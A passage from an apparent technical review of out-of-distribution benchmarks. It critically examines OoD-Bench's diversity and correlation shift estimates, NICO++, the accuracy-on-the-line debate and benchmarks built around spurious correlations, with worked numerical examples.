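| Sand | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 0 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |

Snow is the only background missing from one of the datasets, so diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. On grass, the chance of "cow" falls by 0.4 and the chance of "not cow" rises by 0.4, a total change of 0.8. The change on sand is equally large in the opposite direction. Grass and sand each have a weight of √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.447, so correlation shift is ½ × (0.447 × 0.8 + 0.447 × 0.8) ≈ 0.36.

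If the two datasets swap roles, both numbers stay the same, because the formulas treat training and test data alike. But a classifier trained on the former test set would see all three backgrounds and find no link between background and label, so it would probably do well on the former training set. The numbers therefore can't show which direction is harder.

Neither formula measures changes in how common a shared feature is. Suppose 95% of the training images show grass and 5% show sand, and the test set has the opposite proportions. In both sets, half the images on each background show cows. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then both zero, although the classifier has seen little sand and may do badly on it. This is the subpopulation shift that WILDS measures with worst-group scores.

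### Estimating the shifts with a network

The formulas assume no label shift, which Ye and colleagues enforce by sampling all classes equally often. They also assume a stable labelling rule, meaning that the features that determine the label occur in both datasets and determine it in the same way. If two hospitals disagreed about which growths count as tumours, the method would probably record their disagreement as correlation shift.

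For a real dataset nobody has a list of the features that don't determine the label, so Ye and colleagues let a network find features that differ between training and test data:

1. Train a network to tell whether an example comes from the training or the test environment (their word for a domain or group of domains). The network receives the image and its label. It needs the label because in Colored MNIST, for example, both environments contain digits of both colours, and only the combination of colour and label gives the environment away.
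2. Keep the eight numbers that the network computes from each image before it looks at the label. These take the place of z.
3. Estimate how densely the images of each environment fill this eight-dimensional space, using kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up.
4. Draw 10,000 points from the pooled density. A point counts towards diversity shift if either environment's density there is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift if both densities are above 5 × 10⁻⁴. Points in between count towards neither.

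The eight numbers can also contain information about the features that do determine the label. Ye and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because under their assumptions these features occur in both environments and have the same relationship to the label in each.

OoD-Bench tests the procedure on variants of Colored MNIST with red and green digits. As the correlation between colour and label in the test data moved in steps towards its training value, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, while diversity shift stayed at zero. When the test digits were blue instead, diversity shift rose to 0.93 and correlation shift was zero. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, hardly changed across the red and green variants. The procedure therefore works on an artificial dataset with one obvious feature, which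 is an easy case.

### Where the datasets fall

Ye and colleagues later reworked the code. Their repository, *OoD Bench*, lists new estimates calculated with separate thresholds for each dataset, calibrated so that data without shift give values near zero. The table compares these with the estimates in the paper.

| Dataset | Diversity, paper | Correlation, paper | Diversity, recalibrated | Correlation, recalibrated |
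|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
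| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Most datasets lie close to one axis in both versions. The clearest exception is Office-Home. OoD-Bench puts it in the diversity group, but its two recalibrated values are equal within their error. The paper's value for Camelyon17, 1.07 ± 0.80, is above the theoretical maximum of 1. The recalibrated value, 0.96 ± 0.19, is more plausible.

ImageNet-V2 is a second test set for ImageNet that people can hardly tell from the original, yet networks do worse on it. The paper's estimates classify this difference as correlation shift, and the classification stays the same after the recalibration, although the value halves. The estimates also classify the shift in ImageNet-R as correlation shift, which is harder to believe because the dataset consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a change much like the one in PACS.

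The sizes of the estimates are also doubtful. Ye and colleagues created the correlation shift in NICO and CelebA by choosing which photographs to put in each environment, so the formula can be applied directly to their published counts. NICO contains animals and vehicles in four settings. Animals appear in 30 of the 820 training images taken on snow but in 90 of the 100 test images on snow, and the other settings have equally strong reversals. With the setting as the only feature, NICO's correlation shift is 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.75 for colour in Colored MNIST, and 0.44 for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading feature is gender. By these counts, NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three, but the network's estimate for it is the smallest in the paper, and about level with CelebA's after recalibration. This is probably because a network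 recognises a colour more easily than a beach or a forest, and because the NICO test set has only 400 images. The estimates seem good enough to sort clear cases into two groups, but not to rank datasets within a group.

### Sixteen methods on two groups of datasets

Ye and colleagues then ran ERM and 15 other methods on seven datasets, using a modified version of the DomainBed code. The diversity group had four datasets (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17), and the correlation group had three (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). As in DomainBed, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset and repeated the whole search three times.

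They compare methods by a ranking score. On each dataset a method gets +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is inside. The ranking score is the sum over the group. These are the results for ERM and seven of the other methods:

| Method | Diversity group, mean accuracy (%) | Ranking score | Correlation group, mean accuracy (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
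| RSC | 71.1 | +2 | 61.4 | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7 | +2 | 68.5 | −1 |
| SagNet | 70.4 | +1 | 62.0 | −2 |
| ERM | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 | 0 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 0 | 61.5 | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3 | −1 | 73.0 | 0 |
| VREx | 70.0 | −1 | 71.7 | +1 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 | −1 | 63.7 | +1 |

SagNet trains a network to rely less on image style, and VREx penalises differences in loss between the training domains. RSC, MMD and SagNet have positive scores only in the diversity group, VREx and Group DRO only in the correlation group, and the other ten methods in neither. Ye and colleagues conclude that most methods beat ERM on no more than one kind of shift. They suggest this may be why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found so little progress over ERM, and recommend testing every method on both kinds.

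OoD-Bench also tests the idea on ImageNet-V2, a dataset outside the two groups. If ImageNet-V2 contains correlation shift, the methods that did well in the diversity group should lose their advantage on it. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%, the reverse of their order in the diversity group. This is a sensible test of the map, but a small one, since it covers one dataset and three methods besides ERM.

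### What the ranking score rewards

MMD ties for first place in the diversity group, although its mean accuracy is lower than ERM's. It beats ERM by 0.2 points on PACS, 0.5 on Office-Home and 0.2 on Camelyon17, and loses by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. These results count as three wins and one loss in the score. A user who didn't know which of the four datasets resembled their own problem would do better with ERM.

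The score does not reflect the size of a difference, and it uses only ERM's error bar. On PACS that bar rounds to ±0.0, so CORAL gets +1 for a 0.1-point lead even though its own error is ±0.6. A stricter rule would count a difference only if it exceeded the combined error of both methods. With the published figures, this rule reduces the scores of MMD and SagNet to 0, while RSC keeps +1 because of a 1.3-point gain on PACS.

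In the correlation group, VREx and Group DRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST. On CelebA no method scores above ERM's error bar, and on NICO only RSC does. On Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour and scores 29.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a method can beat ERM and still do no better than chance. Group DRO gets its +1 with 32.5%, and MMD gets one with 50.7%. Only IRM, at 60.2%, and VREx, at 56.3%, are clearly better than chance.

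Ye and colleagues acknowledge that no method beats ERM by a large margin on CelebA or NICO, and conclude that current methods are still vulnerable to spurious correlations. The results support that conclusion more strongly than the idea that some methods specialise in correlation shift.

### Selection rules that follow the groups

Model selection also differs between the groups. Ye and colleagues chose the rule for each dataset mostly by following earlier work:

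| Selection rule | Diversity group | Correlation group |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on the training domains | PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita | none |
| Validation on a separate OOD domain | Camelyon17 | NICO |
| Oracle, validation on the test domain | none | Colored MNIST, CelebA |

OoD-Bench used the oracle because, when the training data contain a misleading correlation, the model with the best validation accuracy on the training domains is often the one that relies on that correlation most. But the selection rule can also change how a method compares with ERM, as it did for IRM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed. A method may therefore do better in the correlation group than in the diversity group because of the kind of shift, the selection rule or both.

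Camelyon17 and NICO are the only pair of datasets from different groups that share a rule. RSC scores above ERM's error bar on both, by 0.2 and 2.2 points. These gains are too small to show that RSC handles both kinds of shift, but they don't fit the claim that each method helps with only one. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run all methods on all seven datasets under each rule.

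### Camelyon17 at 70.3% and at 94.7%

ERM scores 94.7% on Camelyon17 in OoD-Bench and 70.3% in WILDS. That is higher than the 93.2% that Koh and colleagues measured on the training hospitals, so the drop that earned the dataset its place in WILDS has almost disappeared. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | WILDS | OoD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 |
| Starting weights | random | pretrained on ImageNet |
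| Input size in pixels | 96 × 96 | 224 × 224 |
| Hyperparameter search | grid of 9 settings | 20 random settings |
| Repeats | 10 random seeds | 3 full searches |
| ERM accuracy on the test hospital | 70.3% (standard deviation 6.4) | 94.7% (standard error 0.1) |

The split is probably not the cause, because Ye and colleagues kept the designated training and test environments and used the official validation hospital, although their appendix doesn't name the test hospital. Chance isn't the cause either, since the standard error of the WILDS average is only about 2 points. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also reports low scores with the WILDS recipe. A DenseNet-121 trained from scratch reached 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out hospitals.

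Augmentation is a strong candidate. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same slides in which randomly changing the stain colours closed the gap between hospitals, which is why the main WILDS leaderboard for Camelyon17 bars colour augmentation. Ye and colleagues used the augmentation scheme from JiGen, the jigsaw-puzzle method. Such schemes often vary an image's colours, which would make a network less sensitive to the stain.

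*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) adds some evidence on both points. Among many networks trained from scratch on this dataset, those with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the test hospital, and they still varied widely after averaging over ten training runs. Strong augmentation greatly reduced this variation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make OOD accuracy easier to predict from ID accuracy, but it may still raise average OOD accuracy. Some networks reached 95% on the test hospital without pretraining, so it isn't necessary for the OoD-Bench score. No published experiment here changes one factor at a time, so how much each contributes remains unknown.

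The different recipe also changes the comparison between methods. IRM and Group DRO scored below ERM on Camelyon17 in WILDS, but in OoD-Bench they score above it, at 95.0% and 95.2%. Because ERM's error bar is narrow, ten of the 15 methods get a ranking score of +1 on this dataset for gains of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Excluding Camelyon17 would leave RSC, MMD and CORAL with a ranking score of +1 each in the diversity group and lower SagNet's to 0.

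Camelyon17 has about the largest estimated diversity shift on the map and by far the highest accuracy in its group. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how hard a dataset is. They estimated the shift with networks trained to tell hospitals apart. Such a network can use differences in stain between hospitals, even when another network can ignore those differences and detect the tumour.

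### NICO++ and the labelling rule

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, also measure two kinds of shift, but they divide it differently. Their covariate shift compares the distributions of whole images. Formally, it is the largest change, between training and test images, in how much two classifiers can disagree. If any classifier is allowed and the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, it equals

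$$M_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p_{\text{train}}(x) - p_{\text{test}}(x)|\,dx.$$

With the same loss, their concept shift is the share of images that the true labelling rules of the two domains label differently. This share can differ between training and test images, so they report the smaller and the larger value, $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}$ and $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$.

Suppose each image in the cow example contains only a background and an animal. Cows on grass and other animals on sand change the most, with the first falling from 45% of the images to 20% and the second falling by the same amount. Covariate shift over all six combinations is 0.5. Concept shift is zero, because a cow is still a cow on any background. NICO++ therefore counts both diversity shift and correlation shift, which Ye and colleagues separate, as covariate shift. A concept shift would violate the assumptions of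 OoD-Bench.

The published estimates nevertheless find a great deal of concept shift:

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

These values overstate how much the labelling rules differ between the domains of PACS. Taken literally, they mean that the correct label changes with the domain for roughly half the images, but a sketch of a dog and a photo of a dog both have the label "dog", and OoD-Bench finds almost no correlation shift in PACS. The true labelling rules can't be observed, so *NICO++* (2022), the earlier version of the paper, replaces them with two networks, one trained on the source domains and one on the target domains. A network trained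 on photos and paintings makes many mistakes on sketches, so its predictions often differ from those of a network trained on sketches. This difference counts as concept shift, although it is the ordinary failure to generalise that the benchmark should measure.

Zhang and colleagues use the two quantities to bound what any model can achieve. A model's test loss is at least

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}},$$

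where ε<sub>train</sub> is its training loss. They conclude that a good benchmark needs a large covariate shift and a small concept shift, since no method can guess a labelling rule that changes in the test domain. The argument is sound for true labelling rules, but the estimates don't fit the bound. For PACS it gives 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.212, so a model without training errors could reach at most 79% accuracy. ERM averages 85.5% on PACS in DomainBed. The splits differ, with two domains on each side in the NICO++ estimates and three against one in DomainBed, but a gap of this size makes it doubtful that the estimates measure the quantities in the theorem.

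NICO++ is still a useful dataset. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object through search engines instead of reusing old collections. All categories share ten domains, such as grass, water and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own. Having this many domains lets them test one trained model on several unseen ones. Results also vary less between runs. For ERM, the standard deviation between random seeds is 0.10 points on NICO++, compared with 0.82 on PACS and 0.57 on DomainNet, which has more images than NICO++.

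Two of their tests come closer than OoD-Bench to isolating a spurious correlation, because they use the same collection of photographs. In the "random" test, a setting can go with one category in training and another in testing, so it can mislead the model. In the "compositional" test, the main training settings have no such link to particular categories. These are the accuracies of ERM and five of the ten other methods:

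| Method | Random (%) | Compositional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| StableNet | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| EoA | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| JiGen | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| FACT | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| RSC | 75.2 | 75.8 |

StableNet, which weights images to weaken correlations between features, gains 3.2 points in the random test and 0.2 in the compositional one. This supports Ye and colleagues' view that the kind of shift affects which method helps. RSC gains a point with misleading settings and loses 2.2 without them, the opposite of what its OoD-Bench scores suggest. EoA, which combines several models, each made by averaging the weights of many checkpoints, beats ERM by more than 1.5 points in both tests, and FACT and JiGen also improve on ERM in both. Some methods can therefore help with both kinds of shift, at least on these photographs.

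### The taxonomy in 2026

Researchers now use the two categories to design tests as well as to sort existing ones. In March 2026 Ye and colleagues published an extended journal version, *OoDBench+*. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) take the distinction from *OoDBench+* and build splits with diversity shift for tables of numerical data. They hold out a connected region from the middle of each dataset for testing, so a model trained on the rest has to predict values inside the gap. A search algorithm places the region where a simple model predicts worst. They leave correlation shift for later work, partly because it is hard to tell a spurious link from a genuine one in a table.

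Dimitriadis and colleagues infer diversity shift from the loss of performance instead of measuring it with the formula, so their label depends on how they split the data and how badly a model did. On 22 datasets, they compared a model built from smooth curves with LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method. The smooth model lost less performance on 18 of them, and its average advantage was 0.247 in R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean. This average includes an advantage of 2.117 on a dataset of laptop prices, although both models have an R² below zero on its test region and the paper's rule would exclude it. Without that dataset, the average advantage is 0.158.

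## Spurious correlations: whether the test data contain the shift they are meant to test

On most datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, methods designed to ignore spurious correlations do no better than ERM. The methods may not work, or the spurious correlations may still hold in the test data, in which case a model that relies on them loses no accuracy.

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a 2019 study in which researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a clue. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing it at a second hospital would not necessarily reveal the problem. If that hospital also takes many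 of its X-rays after treatment, the tube remains just as good a clue, and the model does well on a domain it has never seen.

### Accuracy on the line

If a researcher trains many models on the same data and plots each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points lie close to a rising straight line on many benchmarks. John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues named this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, also credit 2020 work by Taori and others.

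The usual plot applies a probit transformation to both accuracies. It replaces an accuracy p with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The transformation stretches the scale near 100%, so an improvement from 97.7% to 99.9% counts about as much as one from 50% to 84.1%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write the pattern as

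$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every model } f.$$

ε limits how far a model can be from the line, and the sign of a determines whether the line slopes up or down. If a is negative, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues found strong positive correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on variants of the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on FMoW and iWildCam from WILDS, and on a synthetic task of estimating objects' orientation. The pattern held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17 and on some of the artificial distortions in CIFAR-10-C.

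The pattern only means that ID accuracy predicts which models will do better OOD. A model on the line can still lose a lot of accuracy OOD, as ERM does on FMoW. If the pattern always held, someone could choose between models by comparing their ID accuracies and would have little need for special methods. Researchers have also often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because the models that exploited such correlations most should have had high ID accuracy and low OOD accuracy.

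Teney and colleagues (2023) challenged this reading. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that, with a more diverse selection of models, Teney's group found other patterns on a fraction of real datasets, including some where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Such cases may therefore be nearly absent from earlier work more because of the choice of models than because of the data.

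### When a shortcut costs accuracy

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) interpret the same pattern differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many benchmarks are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, because those correlations do not change in the test data in a way that would harm a model's performance.

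Their idea involves two models. One, f<sub>all</sub>, uses every feature that helps in training, and the other, f<sub>stable</sub>, uses only features whose link to the label is the same in every domain. A benchmark can show the benefit of removing spurious features only if

$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{stable}}) > \text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{all}}).$$

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. One such condition is that the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the test data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo state this condition in words in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

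A small example shows how far is enough. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable feature has a normal distribution with mean 0.9y and variance 1 everywhere. The spurious feature, or shortcut, has mean 1.2y in training and my in the test data, also with variance 1. Given the label, the two features are independent. The best classifier for the training data takes the sign of 0.9 times the stable feature plus 1.2 times the shortcut, and its test accuracy is

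$$\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f_{\text{all}}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.9^2 + 1.2\,m}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 1.2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.54 + 0.8\,m).$$

A classifier that uses only the stable feature has an accuracy of Φ(0.9), or 81.6%, in every domain. It beats f<sub>all</sub> exactly when m is below 0.45. The table shows four values of m and includes a third classifier that gives the shortcut half its optimal weight.

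| Classifier | Same link as in training, m = 1.2 (%) | Weaker link, m = 0.6 (%) | No link, m = 0 (%) | Reversed link, m = −1.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Shortcut at half weight | 92.1 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 53.3 |
| Shortcut at full weight | 93.3 | 84.6 | 70.5 | 33.7 |

When the link between the shortcut and the label is half as strong as in training, both classifiers that use the shortcut still beat the one that doesn't. A benchmark with this shift would rank a method that removed the shortcut below ERM. When the link disappears or reverses, the three classifiers rank in the opposite order to their ranking on the training distribution.

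For a stable feature with mean μ<sub>s</sub>y and a shortcut with training mean μ<sub>c</sub>y, where both numbers are positive, the general condition is

$$m\,\mu_c < \mu_s\left(\sqrt{\mu_s^2 + \mu_c^2} - \mu_s\right).$$

The right-hand side is positive, so in this model any reversal of the shortcut's correlation with the label is enough to make f<sub>all</sub> less accurate than the stable classifier, but a reversal isn't necessary. Extra noise can have the same effect as a weaker correlation. If the shortcut keeps its mean of 1.2y but its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2 in the test data, the accuracy of f<sub>all</sub> falls to 81.0%, just below that of the stable classifier.

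Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a similar experiment with a numerical outcome. They generated data from

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where x is a causal feature, **r** contains non-causal features and s is 1 in training. A linear regression on all features did better than one on x alone when s was also 1 in the test data, and worse when s was −1. They tested only these two values, but the crossover is easy to find if the features are independent with mean zero and variance one. The shift adds (1 − s)²|**b**|² to the squared error of the full regression, while leaving out **r** adds s²|**b**|² to the error of the other. The full regression is therefore better as long as s is above ½. Machlanski and colleagues also warn that a small shift may not be enough to remove a shortcut's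 advantage.

### What can be inferred from the plot

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, so they treat such a correlation as a sign of misspecification. A benchmark without this correlation may still fail to meet the conditions.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows on synthetic and real datasets that noisy data, combined with nuisance features that are irrelevant to the label, can break the usual correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The weak correlation on Camelyon17 in the 2021 study may also be misleading. The dataset's classes are balanced within each hospital, so the weak correlation could come from the large differences between training runs rather than from a reversed shortcut.

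A strong correlation can also mislead, because it depends on which models are in the plot. The formal definition covers every model f, but an experiment includes only models that somebody trained. Suppose that, in the example above with no link in the test data, all the models weight the two features as f<sub>all</sub> does but add random noise of varying strength to their scores, as a crude stand-in for differences in quality. The noise shrinks both probit accuracies by the same factor, so the points lie exactly on a rising line. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy has 64.1% OOD accuracy, and the best model has 93.3% and 70.5%. The plot shows perfect accuracy on the line even though a classifier without the shortcut would reach 81.6% on the test data. Only models that rely less on the shortcut would reveal this, so the variety that Teney and colleagues added matters.

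Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues try to get this variety by using many architectures and varying the pretraining, starting weights and hyperparameters. They also require enough models that one more would change the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17. This many models makes the estimate precise, but doesn't guarantee that some of them ignore the shortcut. Changing the architecture or learning rate doesn't change the training objective, which favours any feature that predicts the label.

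### The audit of existing benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS. They therefore judged these datasets misspecified for evaluating robustness to spurious correlations and recommended a few others instead.

In the later study, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy for some standard splits. It was 0.89 on Terra Incognita with one camera location held out for testing, and 0.86 for models trained on four collections of chest X-rays and tested on a fifth. They also found accuracy on the line on the full test sets of PACS with sketches held out, VLCS with LabelMe held out, Camelyon17 and CivilComments, although the pattern fails on some subsets of the test data.

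The study counts any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. This threshold is loose, because at 0.3 the transformed ID accuracies account for only 9% of the variance in the transformed OOD accuracies, compared with 79% at 0.89. A strong positive correlation is good evidence that a benchmark rewards ordinary accuracy, but a dataset with a correlation just above the threshold could still contain a shift that harms many of the models.

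The sources also disagree about individual datasets. Miller and colleagues list Camelyon17 among the exceptions to accuracy on the line, while the later study, with 944 models, includes it among the datasets that show the pattern. Stanford HAI cites CivilComments as a case where the audit found spurious correlations to be a concern in text as well, but the later study finds a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on that dataset too. Different models, splits or thresholds could explain these differences, so calling a dataset "misspecified" is more informative when all three are reported.

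The choice of held-out domain matters even for a dataset with a reversal built in. On Colored MNIST, ERM learns to rely on colour only when the held-out domain is the third, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. With either of the other domains held out, the training data contain no colour shortcut for ERM to learn. Only one of the three splits therefore tests whether a method can avoid a shortcut that ERM would take, and the usual average over the three hides this.

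According to Stanford HAI, the audit recommends that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid relying on averages across datasets, and consider other ways to select models. The two-feature example has the selection problem that Ye and colleagues described, because validation on the training domains would choose the classifier in the bottom row of the table, which does worst under a reversal. Even a benchmark with the right shift can therefore make a good method look no better than ERM. This probably explains why IRM showed no advantage on Colored MNIST in DomainBed when models were selected by training-domain validation.

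For future datasets, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features and labels occur together without anyone editing the data. A pandemic can change which patients a hospital X-rays and how ill they are, so a marker that used to accompany one diagnosis may start to accompany another. Data from before and after the event would then contain a realistic shift. But such an event can change many things, including the frequency of the disease and the equipment in use, so dataset builders would still need to check that the spurious correlation changed enough to matter.

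### Datasets built to contain a reversal

Lynch and colleagues control the shift in their benchmark, Spawrious, directly by generating the images with a text-to-image model. The images show dogs in different surroundings, and the task is to recognise the breed. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears with its own background in training. In the many-to-many version, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds, so a background narrows the choice of breed but does not identify it. The pairings change in the test data. All classes have the same number of images, so the result is not affected by a change in class frequencies.

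The differences between methods are much larger on Spawrious than on DomainBed. Using a tuning procedure taken from DomainBed, Lynch and colleagues found that ERM was the worst of the methods they tested, 7.30 points below the best on average. This supports the argument that real differences between methods don't show up on the older suites, but it doesn't establish how often those differences would matter on photographs that weren't designed to reveal them.

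Results on medical data are less encouraging. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and flipped them in the test environment. Some methods beat ERM, but the improvement was significant only when the correlation was extreme. ERM then relied on it completely and scored worse than chance on the test environment, so even a mediocre model could beat it. The specialised methods still did much worse than ERM trained on the original data, an approximation of a model that ignores the artificial correlation.

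That comparison gives a better upper bound than the usual oracle. The clinical study also includes a reference model, OracleID, which scores exceptionally well on the test environment but relies entirely on the spurious correlation there. Because that correlation is flipped in the test environment, OracleID would transfer very poorly to other environments. The gap between ERM and OracleID therefore overstates how much a method could gain by learning features that work in every environment.

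Adding a domain can make the reversal easier or harder to detect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST, in two versions. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy on the worst test domain stayed far below the median. When it did so only 20% of the time, the worst accuracy was much closer to the median, and the standard deviation across domains fell to single digits.

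Pooling the training domains explains both results, if the domains are equally large and shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time. With the 10% domain held out, the first version has training domains of 90%, 80% and 70%. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time on average, which makes it a better clue than shape, but a model that uses it scores about 10% on the test domain. In the second version, the training domains are 90%, 80% and 20%, so colour agrees only 63% of the time on average. Shape is now the better clue, and training on the pooled data does not favour colour. The same is true when any of the other three domains is held out. The second version contains two domains with a reversed link, but it is a weaker test of whether a method avoids shortcuts, because the training data already show that colour is unreliable.

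### Whether a reversal is a fair test

A benchmark in which no correlation reverses between training and test data may represent deployment fairly. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. They trained some models only on features that causally influence the outcome. In every task, models trained on all available features were more accurate than these, both in the training domain and in new ones.

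Machlanski and colleagues question what this shows about causal features. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many features that Nastl and Hardt classed as causal were among those whose link to the outcome changed most between domains. Place of birth and race in the income data are examples. For many features classed as non-causal, the link changed little or not at all. The classification may have been wrong, or unmeasured variables may have affected both the features and the outcome. In either case, the models built on the supposedly causal features lacked the stability that causal models should have in theory.

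But this objection doesn't change the practical result that someone predicting income in a new domain would have done better with all the features. Non-causal links can also be dependable. Symptoms don't cause an illness, but a model that ignored them when diagnosing it would lose useful information. Nobody chose these 16 tasks for containing a reversal, so they are better evidence about ordinary use than Spawrious is, at least for data of this kind.

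The worst case also needn't be typical. In the two-feature example, the classifier that uses the shortcut is 3.0 points more accurate than the stable one when the link is half as strong as in training, and 47.9 points less accurate when the link reverses. If these were the only two kinds of deployment, the stable classifier would be more accurate on average if reversals made up more than about 6% of them. If reversals made up 2%, a company that recommends films might still use the shortcut, but a hospital might not, because missing a collapsed lung does far more harm than losing a few points of average accuracy. A benchmark can measure the difference in accuracy in each case, but not how often each case occurs.

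*NICO++* advises keeping concept shift small. In principle, a dataset can follow this advice and still reverse the correlation between background and label, because the reversal leaves the true labelling rule unchanged. But the published estimates of concept shift come from comparing two trained networks. If the correlation reverses between domains, each network can learn the version in its own domain, and their disagreement will count as concept shift. A builder who used this estimate to choose datasets could reject the ones that best test reliance on spurious features.

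In this debate, a "misspecified" benchmark is one that is unsuitable for testing whether a method has removed a harmful shortcut. FMoW is a poor test of this for IRM because it shows accuracy on the line, but it is still good for measuring how accurate a model is on recent African images, and whether more data or a larger network improves this. Colored MNIST has one split where relying on a shortcut lowers accuracy, but results on that split don't show how a method performs on satellite images. If a method did well on that split and also matched ERM on FMoW, the results would be evidence that it can avoid a shortcut when one fails, and that avoiding shortcuts loses little accuracy when none fails.

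## OODSelect: failures hidden inside an average

Even when models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy on a test set as a whole, the opposite can be true for some of its examples. Suppose a researcher tests three models on OOD data that contain two kinds of case:

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Four fifths of the OOD data (%) | Remaining fifth (%) | All OOD data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
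| A | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 40 | 80 |

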